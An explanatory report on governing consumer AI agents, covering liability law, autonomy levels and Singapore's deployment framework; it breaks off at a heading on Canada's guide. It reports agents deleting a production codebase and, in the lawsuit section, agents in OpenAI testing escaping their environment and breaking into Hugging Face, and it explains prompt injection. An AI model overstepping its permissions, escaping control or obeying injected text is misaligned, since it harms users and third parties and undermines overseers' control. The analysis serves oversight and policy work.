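# Governing AI agents that act for their users: identity, accountability, loyalty and national values

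## What changes when software acts for a person

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction. For example, an agent can buy a plane ticket for a user who would get a list of flights from a chatbot. In September 2026, Meta released Muse and OpenAI released Dots, consumer agents that can send email, browse the web and spend the user's money. Governing such agents means using laws, technical standards, contracts and company procedures to determine what an agent may do, on whose authority, and who is accountable for the result.

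Computer scientists were already using "agent" in the 1990s for anything that perceives an environment and acts on it. Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, later widened the range of tasks such software could attempt. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, finds no agreed definition of "agent" and focuses instead on what agents do.

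In law, an agent is somebody with authority to act for another person, and can bind that person to a contract. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, warn against confusing this with the computing term. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (Stanford, 2025) explains that Chinese writers have to choose between the two ideas. Some use *dàilǐ*, a representative or proxy, and others use *zhìnéngtǐ*, an intelligent entity. Governance has to deal with both, because a machine that acts needs to be controlled, and one that acts as a proxy must also answer to the person it represents.

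### How an agent works

Suppose a user in Toronto asks an agent to book a refundable return flight to Singapore for at most 1,500 dollars. The agent uses a language model, which only produces text, and software that turns some of that text into actions. The model receives the user's message, standing instructions from the company that runs the agent, and often some stored notes about the user. It drafts a plan to search for fares, discard the non-refundable ones, compare the rest, enter the passenger's details and pay. Then it writes a request for a tool, such as a fare search with an origin, a destination and two dates. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's text, which the model uses to choose the next step. If the cheapest fare has sold out, it revises the plan. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or a question for the user, or until it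 reaches a limit on time or cost.

Opening the traveller's airline account or charging her card requires a credential. A credential is digital evidence, such as a password or a signed token, that proves identity or permission to another system. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Dots can sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords, and that a feature called Wallet completes purchases once the user approves them. An airline that receives a correct password may be unable to tell whether a person or a program entered it.

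Several parties are involved in the booking. The traveller is the user, and here she is also the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. When a secretary books a trip for her firm, she is the user and the firm is the principal. The developer is the company or person that builds the model or the agent product. The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent in its own business or service, as a travel agency might on its website. Meta is both developer and deployer of Muse, because it builds Muse and runs it for the public. Anyone else the booking affects is a third party, such as the airline, the bank behind the card, or the companion whose passport number the agent enters.

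### Differences of kind and of degree

Search engines and chatbots leave it to a person to act on what they provide. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook for federal employees, distinguishes generative AI, which may describe what to do, from agents, which can attempt to do it. With agents, wrong or biased output remains a problem, and officials also have to worry about unauthorised actions, unclear permissions and records too poor to show what happened. An agent's mistake can also cost money immediately, as when it makes a bad purchase, while bad travel advice usually costs nothing until someone follows it.

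Effects in the world therefore separate agents from chatbots in kind. They do not separate agents from older automation, since trading bots were spending money long before language models existed. The contrast with those programs lies elsewhere. An ad-buying platform or a trading bot, Tang and Saadé point out, had a fixed objective and a narrow set of permitted actions, so an observer could list most of its possible behaviour and failures at the design stage. Nobody can write that list for an agent. A fixed script for the Singapore trip would query three named websites and stop. An agent might open an account on a fourth site and accept its terms, or buy two one-way tickets because they cost less. Tests of the script can cover nearly everything it will do, while tests of the agent only sample its behaviour. (Some products with the label "agent" are really scripts with a language model inside,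 and for them the older kind of testing still works.)

Exposure to untrusted content is also close to a difference in kind. To find a fare, the agent must read pages that strangers wrote, and the model takes in those pages as text, just as it takes in the user's request. A sentence in a hotel review can then work as a command. This is called prompt injection, where an agent wrongly treats text in a web page, email or file as an instruction. Attackers have long hidden commands in the data that ordinary software reads, but programmers can usually keep the two apart there, which is harder in a language model because both arrive as plain language.

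The other differences are of degree, though some are large. People have always delegated authority, for example to travel agents and to budgeting apps that read bank accounts, but the authority they delegate is now broader. A civil society expert whom Mohanty interviewed called the access that agents need to personal data and operating systems "unprecedented". An agent that can see the whole screen and click on it may also bypass the permissions that the user set in each app.

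Long unsupervised runs raise the odds that something goes wrong. One industry leader described the danger to Mohanty as the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps, which is a fair approximation for short runs. If each step fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, that chance is 18% over twenty steps, close to the 20% that multiplication gives. Over a hundred steps it is 63%, while multiplication gives 100%. Real agents can do better than this model because they catch some of their own mistakes, or worse because one early mistake can spoil every later step. Some failures are also permanent. An executive told Mohanty about agents that deleted a company's entire production codebase.

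Software acted at scale before agents, as in spam and faulty batch jobs. The Government of Canada cites mass emails and bulk updates as cases where an agent's small mistake escalates quickly. Agents now let a person who cannot program start such a job with a sentence.

Dealings between agents have a precedent in financial markets, where programs have traded with one another for years under the rules of an exchange. Consumer agents have fewer shared rules. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how a consumer's agent can deal securely with a business's agent, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). An agent may also pass part of its task to another agent. This is one form of delegation, the grant of authority by a principal to an agent or by one agent to another, and it can extend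 the traveller's permission to a system she has never heard of.

Chris Riley, who runs the Data Transfer Initiative, an organisation that works on moving personal data between services, thinks people overrate how new this is. *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI* (Riley, 2026) describes an arrangement that predates agents: someone ships a piece of software, the software contacts a source of personal data, the user authorises that source to release the data, and the software uses it and perhaps passes it on. Riley argues that agents add speed and reduce friction but leave the responsibilities unchanged. He seems right about who owes what to whom, since nothing in the list above removes the company behind the software or the person who switched it on. But he is describing a flow of data, and an agent also spends money and accepts terms. Nobody can list its actions beforehand, as they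 could with a more predictable program, so the people responsible know less in advance about what they will have to answer for.

### Levels of autonomy

How much less they know depends on how much the agent does alone. The Government of Canada divides this into four levels, using the example of scheduling a meeting. The right-hand column below applies the same levels to the Toronto booking.

| Level | Scheduling a meeting | Booking the flight |
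|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Software suggests times; a person chooses one and sends the invitations | The agent lists refundable fares; the traveller books |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | The system proposes a time and drafts an invitation for approval | The agent fills in the booking form and waits for the traveller to confirm payment |
| 3. High autonomy | The system schedules the meeting under delegated permissions, logs its actions and notifies the user | The agent buys a ticket within the 1,500-dollar limit and sends the receipt |
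| 4. Adaptive autonomy | The system monitors availability, proposes or makes changes within set constraints and refers exceptions to a person | The agent keeps watching fares, rebooks if the price falls, and asks about anything outside its limits |

The largest step is from level 2 to level 3, where the agent no longer needs human approval, meaning a person's confirmation before it carries out an action. At level 4, the agent may act on an instruction that is weeks old, and the traveller may have changed her mind without telling anyone.

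A single product can work at several levels, even within one errand. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The agent notices the drop and checks the store's price-match policy unprompted, which looks like level 4. It starts a refund request only once the user approves, which is level 2. A rule about particular actions, such as payments, would be easier to apply to Dots than a rule that sorted whole products by autonomy.

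### How many people use agents

Meta opened Muse to users in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. On 21 October its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people had set one up and that a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, and Osmonbekov lists travel booking among the things Muse can do, so the Toronto request is ordinary. Fewer people use Muse regularly than have set it up. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* draws on internal data from some weeks after the launch, when just over 3 million people gave Muse a prompt in a given week and just over 4 million used it in some way.

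OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September, at first for subscribers to its $100-a-month plan, and described them in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents". *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December the company opened them to the $20 plan and brought them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Forlini gives no count of Dots users. ChatGPT, the service that contains Dots, has more than 100 million paying subscribers, including those on business plans, and about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Those figures indicate how far Dots could spread, but they don't measure how many people have turned them on.

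Spending through agents is still tiny. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Stripe, the payment company that handles Muse's purchases, recorded $20 million in agent-placed orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Over the same period a year earlier, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds, about two thousand times as much. But on the merchant network behind Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), agents placed 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 peak season, at an average of $218 against $98 for direct purchases. Forter sells services to online merchants and has an interest in the trend, but its figure is consistent with Stripe's because almost any growth from near zero yields a large multiple. At Forter's average, Stripe's $20 million comes to roughly 92,000 orders.

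Part of the reason may be that people are reluctant to let software pay for them. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Legislators and standards bodies are therefore writing rules with little evidence from everyday use, for a practice that reached the mass market about three months ago.

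### What the traveller would have to trust

Suppose the agent buys a ticket for 1,480 dollars, and the traveller later finds that the price was in US dollars and that "refundable" meant a voucher.

The airline saw a valid login and a valid card, but it cannot be sure whether the traveller, her agent or a thief used them. She set a price limit and a condition, but the airline had no record of either, so it could not check what she had permitted. The agent may also serve interests other than hers. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, and a company that earns more from one seller than from another has a reason to steer users towards the first. It is also unclear whose rules apply, because the traveller is in Canada, while the airline, the booking site and the agent's developer may each be in another country and have their own terms. Mohanty lists liability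 and cross-border disputes among the unresolved issues, and finds no settled way to divide responsibility for a mistake among the companies involved.

No traveller can investigate all this before each booking. People who buy a ticket from a human travel agent don't investigate the agent either, because they can rely on licences, card refunds and courts. Riley calls the missing equivalent for AI agents "trust infrastructure", meaning dull, transparent, effective institutions that test and validate trust on people's behalf. The term also covers the standards and technical systems that let people rely on an agent without checking it themselves.

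What such institutions should supply depends on what trust is. Riley borrows four views of trust from David Broniatowski, a professor at George Washington University. In the technocratic view, trust is a metric to optimise, such as the share of test bookings that an agent gets right. In the relational view, trust grows out of social ties, as when the traveller tries an agent because her friends use one. In the pragmatic view, trust rests on institutions and established practices, such as the card refund. The critical view considers trust in terms of political and economic power, and would start with the company that collects the fee. Riley thinks the gap is in pragmatic trust. He reasons that relational trust already seems present, since the public took up OpenClaw, an open-source agent with a poor security record, without any institutional protection. But OpenClaw's early adopters may not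 be representative of everyone else. If only 23% of adults trust AI with a transaction, relational trust is weak too, at least where money is involved.

Writers on agent governance disagree about which institutions to build, and about whether anyone needs to build new ones. Six views have serious support:

- Existing law already makes people and companies answer for what their agents do, so courts and regulators should apply it before legislators add to it.
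- Organisations that use agents must limit what those agents can reach and keep a person in charge of them.
- Every agent needs a provable identity and a mandate, meaning a checkable record of what it may do, for whom, within what limits and until when.
- Independent bodies should examine agents and vouch for those that pass, because users cannot do the checking themselves.
- An agent must be loyal to its user, which obliges its provider to put the user's interests ahead of its own and its partners'.
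- The state should set which decisions agents may take and which must stay with people.

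## The view that existing law already makes people and companies answer for agents

An AI agent has no legal personality, which means it cannot own property, make contracts, sue or be sued. It cannot buy a plane ticket in its own name or pay for a mistake with its own money. A court deciding who made a purchase can therefore choose only among people and companies: the user who gave the instruction, the company that runs the agent, the company that built its model, and the seller.

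Supporters of this view think courts already know how to decide who is responsible for what an agent does. Courts can draw on contract law and on agency law, which settles when one person's acts bind another. Where an agent causes harm, they can apply negligence, which makes people pay for damage they cause by failing to take reasonable care, or product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products. The law firm Baker McKenzie argues in a client alert that more of this law applies to agents than to chatbots. Disputes over chatbots mostly concern content, whereas agents get into computer systems and commit their users to deals, and judges have long ruled on people who do such things.

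Courts also have the advantage of ruling after a dispute, when its facts are known, whereas a legislator who writes a statute on consumer agents today has to guess how people will use them. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, warn that treating software as a legal person, as some legal theorists expect the law will eventually have to do, could shield companies from liability, since the software would be held liable but would have nothing to pay with.

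### When an agent's acts bind somebody else

A legal agency relationship begins when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. The agent then has actual authority to do what the principal expressly instructs and, because no instruction covers everything, whatever else it reasonably believes she wants.

Desai and Riedl illustrate this with an assistant who learns at three in the afternoon that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask how to send it. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, though UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. He probably had authority to do so, since a reasonable person in his place could have thought the boss cared more about the deadline than the price.

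Apparent authority depends on what the other party could reasonably believe because of something the principal said or did. Suppose a firm gives a salesman business cards and a company email address, but privately tells him never to offer more than 10% off. If he offers a customer 15%, the firm may have to honour the discount, because the customer had no way to know about the limit. Desai and Riedl point out that without such a rule, principals could keep the good bargains their agents made and disown the bad ones, and soon nobody would deal with agents.

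Vicarious liability covers harm to others. An employer must pay when a delivery driver wrongfully injures a cyclist on his rounds, even if the employer chose the driver carefully and trained him well. The wrong counts as the employer's because the driver committed it in the course of his work.

For AI agents, Baker McKenzie treats these doctrines as questions of evidence about what permissions, credentials and instructions the company gave the agent, and how it presented the agent's authority to customers. A shop that lets an agent issue refunds and introduces it as the service desk would struggle to deny responsibility for a refund the agent issued.

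Vicarious liability fits AI agents awkwardly because it requires a wrongdoer, and software does not commit legal wrongs. A court can still hold the company liable by treating the agent as the company's tool and the agent's actions as the company's own. This is harsher on the company in one respect, because an employer can sometimes avoid liability by proving that an employee was on a personal errand, but a company can hardly argue that about its software.

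### Contracts that software makes

Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, nobody can escape a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that initiates an action, or responds to electronic records, without a person reviewing it at the time. Baker McKenzie thinks this definition is broad enough to cover modern AI agents.

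The proviso leaves courts the hard question of when to attribute an agent's action to its user. Attribution was easy for an ordering system that bought more paper whenever stock fell below fifty boxes, because the owner had chosen the rule that produced the order. An AI agent may choose something that its user never specified, or even something she ruled out. To bind her to that choice, a court needs another reason, such as her decision to give the agent her card and let it shop.

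### An early case

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for $1,630.36 and then applied. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the correct rule.

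Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". In his view the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there. He found negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

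The Air Canada decision gives the existing-law view considerable support. The company tried to separate itself from its software, and the tribunal rejected the attempt in one paragraph without any AI statute. But the chatbot only gave information and didn't buy anything or change any records, so the tribunal had no reason to discuss authority and did not use agency law at all. A small-claims ruling also doesn't bind other courts. The least noticed part of the decision, which may matter most for agents, is that the tribunal did not have to decide whether Air Canada's contract terms protected it, because the airline relied on those terms but never filed them.

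### Autonomy as a defence

Baker McKenzie finds few US court decisions that refer to AI agents explicitly. The one it describes, Amazon's case against Perplexity, is about whether a user's agent may enter a website against the owner's wishes, not who is liable for an agent's mistakes. On liability, California's legislature acted before the courts had built up a body of rulings.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers the company that trained the model, the company that adapted it, and the business or person that used it, so it would now bar Air Canada's argument in California.

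The section took effect on 1 January 2026 (California, 2025). Defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or present evidence of comparative fault. Comparative fault lets a court divide the blame, for example between a company whose agent misread an instruction and a user who wrote a careless one. The section removes one defense, but it creates no new duty and doesn't guarantee anyone compensation.

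A developer that may not argue "the agent did it by itself" could still make much the same excuse by arguing that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. With agents, that is often true of the details, but courts don't usually require anyone to foresee the details. In most negligence cases, it is enough that a reasonable person would have foreseen the general kind of harm. The argument becomes weaker as more people learn that agents exceed their instructions.

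A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 will test this. It concerns an incident in July, when agents in one of the company's tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and the doctrine of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms the community at large. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint cites OpenAI's own account to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that the company ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped their test environment.

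OpenAI has publicly responded that California singled it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. That complaint about fairness has some force, but it also seems to help the state, because a risk that the whole industry has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. Even if California wins, plaintiffs in other cases would still have to show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI built the agents, ran them and kept the test records, so it holds all the relevant knowledge. A travel agency that rents a model has no such records and could argue more plausibly that it did not foresee the harm.

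### The European Union's product liability rules

Foreseeability matters less in Europe, where product liability does not depend on fault, so an injured person does not have to prove that anybody was careless. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

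Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's phone or on a remote server she pays for monthly. Free and open-source software is exempt when its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. Software supplied in exchange for personal data generally counts as commercial too.

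The manufacturer is liable, and both the developer of an AI system and the maker of a defective component count as manufacturers. If one company sells a shopping agent that runs on another company's faulty model, a person the agent harms can recover the full amount from either company, and the two can then argue between themselves about who bears it. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, she can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A distributor is liable only if it fails, within a month of her request, to identify either a responsible company in the Union or its own supplier.

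Under the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The European Union states in the preamble that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, so a company has a weak defence if it argues that it did not expect what its agent did. A company also stays liable when an outsider exploits a weakness in its product. If an agent was defective because it was so easy to fool, the provider cannot reduce the damages it owes for a prompt injection by blaming the attacker.

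The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be close to impossible against a company whose model even its own engineers cannot fully explain, so the directive eases the burden in several ways:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
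- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that the best scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may withdraw that defence for particular kinds of product. The directive does not let a company limit its liability to an injured person by contract, including through its terms of service.

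All of this covers only certain losses. The table applies the rules to five mistakes that an agent might make.

| What the agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Deletes family photos that exist nowhere else | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| Deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because it excludes data with a professional use |
| Orders the wrong dose of a medicine, which makes the user ill | Yes, if a defect caused it |
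| Sends the user's medical records to a stranger | Not for the breach of privacy alone, though data protection law may help |
| Buys a ticket that the user did not want | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The last row describes the most ordinary thing that can go wrong with a consumer agent, which is that it spends money badly. Legislators wrote product liability law for dangers such as exploding bottles and faulty brakes. The revision extends it to lost data but not to badly spent money. Other laws, including contract law, still apply to such losses.

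The new rules may also take effect unevenly across member states. A directive binds private companies only through national law, and the law firm Covington (2025) notes that every member state has to update its law by 9 December. In June, Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, found that many were not progressing. Timing could also affect which rules apply to a product. Dots reached the European Economic Area a week before the cut-off, so the version Europeans first received may fall under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. A later update that substantially modified Dots would bring it under the new directive.

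### Who pays for the wrong ticket

Suppose the Toronto traveller's agent buys her a non-refundable ticket to Singapore for 1,480 dollars, but her plans change and she wants her money back.

She might start with the airline and argue that she never agreed to this ticket. The agent had no actual authority to buy it, since she had told it to buy a refundable one. But the airline saw only her login and her card, both of which she had given to the agent. A court could find apparent authority or treat the use of her login as her own act, and either way the contract probably stands. Her case would be stronger if the agent had passed her condition to the airline's booking system and the system had sold the wrong fare anyway, because the airline could not then reasonably believe that she wanted it. She would also have a case if the airline's page had described the fare misleadingly, though a judge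 would have to decide whether a person can "rely" on a page that only her software read.

She could also turn to her bank. Desai and Riedl point out that card customers can set up alerts for large transactions and can contest a payment after the fact, through a process called a chargeback. An alert might let her stop the purchase within minutes. A chargeback looks less promising, because the airline delivered the ticket it sold and she supplied the card for this purpose.

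She could also make a claim against the company that provides the agent. The company made the mistake, at least in the everyday sense, and she has a contract with it. But Desai and Riedl expect such contracts to disclaim perfect operation, as other software contracts do. Consumer protection law overrides some disclaimers, but how far it would do so here is uncertain and varies between countries. A negligence claim would also be difficult, because common-law courts are wary of awarding damages for purely financial loss. Negligent misrepresentation, the claim that succeeded against Air Canada, is one of the exceptions.

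That exception requires that she relied on a statement, so the outcome may depend on how the agent worked. If it showed her a summary reading "refundable, 1,480 dollars" and she pressed confirm, she relied on a false statement and her case looks much like Moffatt's. If it bought the ticket alone and sent her a receipt, she had no statement to rely on before the purchase. This claim therefore weakens as the agent does more without her, which is an odd result for law that supporters hope will govern autonomous software.

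The developer of the underlying model is even harder for her to hold liable. If it is a separate company, it has no contract with her and told her nothing. Moving the case from Toronto to Lisbon would not help, because the European directive does not cover a wasted fare. The provider may be able to recover money from the developer under a contract, but that helps only once the provider has paid her.

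So the traveller may well bear the loss herself, even though her instruction was clear and she was not careless. Existing law readily treats the purchase as hers. A defender of the view can answer that delegation has always worked this way. If she had sent a forgetful assistant to buy the ticket, the airline could have kept the fare then too. But she could have claimed the money from the assistant, since an agent who exceeds his authority is answerable to his principal. With software, the nearest substitute is a claim against the provider, which wrote the contract.

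Enforcement also takes money and time. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's promise and faced an opponent that filed little evidence, but still applied for the refund in November 2022 and didn't get a ruling until February 2024. Many people would give up 1,480 dollars rather than spend fifteen months pursuing it.

### Too many makers and nobody to deter

The critics' more basic objection is that agency law assumes a relationship between two parties who have agreed to it, while an AI agent is the work of several companies that may never have dealt with one another. With an agent that books flights, one company trains the model, another writes its standing instructions and sells the product, and a third supplies the fare search, which might wrongly label a ticket "flexible". The user's request may also be vague. Agency law does have rules for chains of human agents, but each person in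 such a chain has agreed to act for somebody and can answer for it.

Desai and Riedl concede that software cannot agree to anything and that punishment does not deter it, and they give both points considerable weight. A human agent who oversteps may lose his pay, have to cover the deal himself, or face punitive damages, and these risks keep most agents in line. Desai and Riedl conclude that it would be a mistake to apply agency law directly to AI agents. They note that Noam Kolt, a legal scholar with whom they disagree on much else, also finds no simple equivalent of agency law's mechanisms for AI agents.

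According to Desai and Riedl, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest presuming that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. A court could then apply rules that depend on intention without deciding whether the software has a mind, and it would hold the people behind the program responsible for the result. Desai and Riedl dislike the idea because it encourages people to credit software with human capacities. Even if they are right, Ayres and Balkin's underlying question of who should be responsible for the use of AI, and under what conditions, remains.

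A more direct answer is that the law can deter companies even if it can't deter programs. A provider that has to pay for its agent's mistakes will build a more careful agent. This reasoning is sound, and it explains why California and the European Union both aimed their rules at developers and other companies. But it works only where the company has to pay, and the company may not have to pay for the wrong ticket.

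Desai and Riedl's own proposal instead uses agency law as a design specification, a list of the harms people have learned to expect from agents and the goals a good agent should meet. Engineers then look for ways to meet those goals in software. Agency law requires an agent to stay within its authority, so the system should have hard limits on what it can do. It also protects third parties who need to know whom they are dealing with, so the system should tell them. The list also includes loyalty to the principal, which Desai and Riedl find missing from current computer science.

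In their view, much of the machinery for governing agents already exists. Programs deal with one another through application programming interfaces, or APIs, which are fixed formats for requests and replies. To buy something, an agent must send the seller a correctly formatted order containing whatever information the seller requires. Their example is a shopper named Marla who asks an agent for the best phonograph under $500. The agent queries several shops, recommends one at $399 and asks for her consent before sending her card details. Her bank also notifies her of the purchase if she has set an alert for those over $250. A seller could also refuse any order that doesn't identify the principal and the extent of the agent's authority. Human agency law cannot guarantee such disclosure, because a human agent can lie and the law can only punish him afterwards.

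The argument is persuasive for shops that sell through an API. But an agent that signs in to ordinary web pages with its user's password, as Dots can, doesn't have to meet the conditions a seller might put in an API. The argument depends on the seller's cooperation, which in this case amounts to accepting a valid password. The proposal also changes the view it is meant to support, because if good results depend on how companies design their agents and shops, existing law is enough only if it gives them a reason to design them well.

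The law can divide damages among the companies and the user in several ways. The European Union makes each responsible company liable for the full amount and leaves the companies to divide it among themselves, so the injured person does not have to work out whose component failed. It also lets a small software firm agree in advance with the larger company using its component that the larger company will not seek the money back. California lets courts divide liability according to fault. Baker McKenzie advises companies to allocate and document responsibilities along the supply chain beforehand. That makes sense for businesses with lawyers but does little for a user who has to accept the standard terms.

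Under a familiar test from the economics of law, the loss falls on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. In the flight example, that is probably the agent's provider. The traveller had already stated her condition and the airline did not know about it, while the agent could have checked the fare rules or asked her before paying. Courts could move towards this result by refusing to enforce disclaimers when an agent ignores a clear instruction, or legislators could extend no-fault liability to such purchases. Providers would respond by charging more or asking for approval more often, and some users might prefer to keep the risk. The rule would also require a reliable record of the user's instructions, since a traveller whose plans have changed has an incentive to claim she set a condition when she did not.

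## The view that organisations must limit their agents and keep a person in charge

Liability law takes effect only after something has gone wrong. Singapore's government and Canada's federal public service start earlier, with the organisation that is about to deploy an agent. In their view, it should limit what the agent can access, monitor it, be able to stop it, and name a person who is accountable for it.

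Supporters put these duties on the deployer because it controls the agent. The deployer also knows what job it wants done, and therefore which powers the agent can do without, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether its customer is a florist or a hospital. Such limits also work even if the language model is unreliable. An agent whose login only lets it search for fares can't use that login to spend the user's money, however badly it misreads its instructions.

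### Singapore's framework

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industries, has set out this approach in detail. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. It has four "dimensions": bounding the risks, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and ensuring that the people who work or deal with the agent use it responsibly.

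To bound the risks, an organisation first assesses them before launch. IMDA treats risk as a combination of how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. The harm depends on whether the agent can see confidential data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse the change. For example, people can move a meeting that an agent has scheduled, but they can't unsend an email it has sent to a customer. Mistakes are more likely when the task is complex, when the agent chooses its own steps, and when it reads outside content that may contain a prompt injection.

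An organisation can reduce the risk by giving the agent fewer tools or less freedom in using them. For example, a coding assistant that already has current documentation may not need web search. IMDA also suggests written procedures that the agent must follow, and sealed-off computing environments for dangerous jobs such as running code. An organisation can limit tools and freedom separately. A fare-finding agent could be free to plan its own search but have only read access to travel sites, so it might give bad advice but could not make a wrong booking.

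Accountability is harder to arrange because several teams and suppliers are usually involved in one agent. In IMDA's illustration, senior leaders decide which uses to permit, product staff build and test the agent, security staff look for ways to attack it, and the employees who use it attend training and report faults. A company that buys an agent should set out the supplier's obligations in a contract. If the supplier offers no logs of the agent's actions or no way to restrict its access, IMDA advises the company to consider another product or give the agent a less sensitive job.

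IMDA also wants a person's approval at "significant checkpoints", of which it gives four kinds:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in a medical or legal matter.
- Irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments.
- Unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Anything the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

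The technical controls continue for as long as the agent is in use. Before launch, testers check whether the agent completes its task, uses the right tools in the right order, and stops for approval when company rules require it. They repeat each test with small variations, because an agent can respond differently to the same request. The organisation then releases the agent gradually, perhaps to experienced staff first, and sets up automatic alerts. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, but a serious alert stops the agent until someone has investigated.

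Customers who deal with a company's agent need to know that it is an agent, what it may do and which person to contact when it goes wrong. Employees who work through agents need training. IMDA worries that agents will take over the entry-level tasks new staff learn from, and that companies will end up with supervisors who have never done the work they supervise.

Compliance with the framework is voluntary, though Conventus Law, a legal publisher, notes that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents. A company can ignore the framework without penalty until its agent harms somebody. A claimant might then cite it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

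### How companies have applied it

IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026, adding more than ten case studies. The law firm Rajah & Tann, whose head of technology law contributed to the update, describes several in its summary, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*.

Dayos, a company that sells business automation, built an agent to handle every request to its own IT department. For each type of request, the company assessed how serious a mistake would be, how easily staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically oversee the work. The agent resets passwords on its own, and the company audits those actions every two weeks. When a mistake would be moderately serious and only partly reversible, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, but waits for a person's approval. The agent has no means of making high-severity changes, such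 as modifying someone's permissions, so a tired employee can't approve one by accident.

CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, asks for approval more often. By default, it needs permission to edit a file, run a command, contact a network or use an external tool. It explains complicated commands in plain English so that users know what they are approving. Users can approve some commands in advance, but CodeBuddy asks again if automatic monitoring flags one as suspicious. These are companies' accounts of their own systems, so they are better evidence of how to design controls than of how well the controls work.

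A week before the update, IMDA published *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), separate advice on the popular open-source agent. An agent instructed to "ask before deleting anything" may still fail to ask, so IMDA recommends that separate software hold back the action until a person agrees. It also wants the emergency stop, the logs and the limits on outgoing connections kept in a system that the agent cannot reach or change.

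Deployers should also test the approval step. In IMDA's example, a tester tells OpenClaw to "clean up the folder" and checks that it pauses, shows a preview and waits before deleting files. The tester should also refuse permission and see what the agent does next. IMDA advises individuals not to use the open-source version for financial transactions or sensitive personal data, which would rule out the Toronto booking.

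### Canada's guide for public servants

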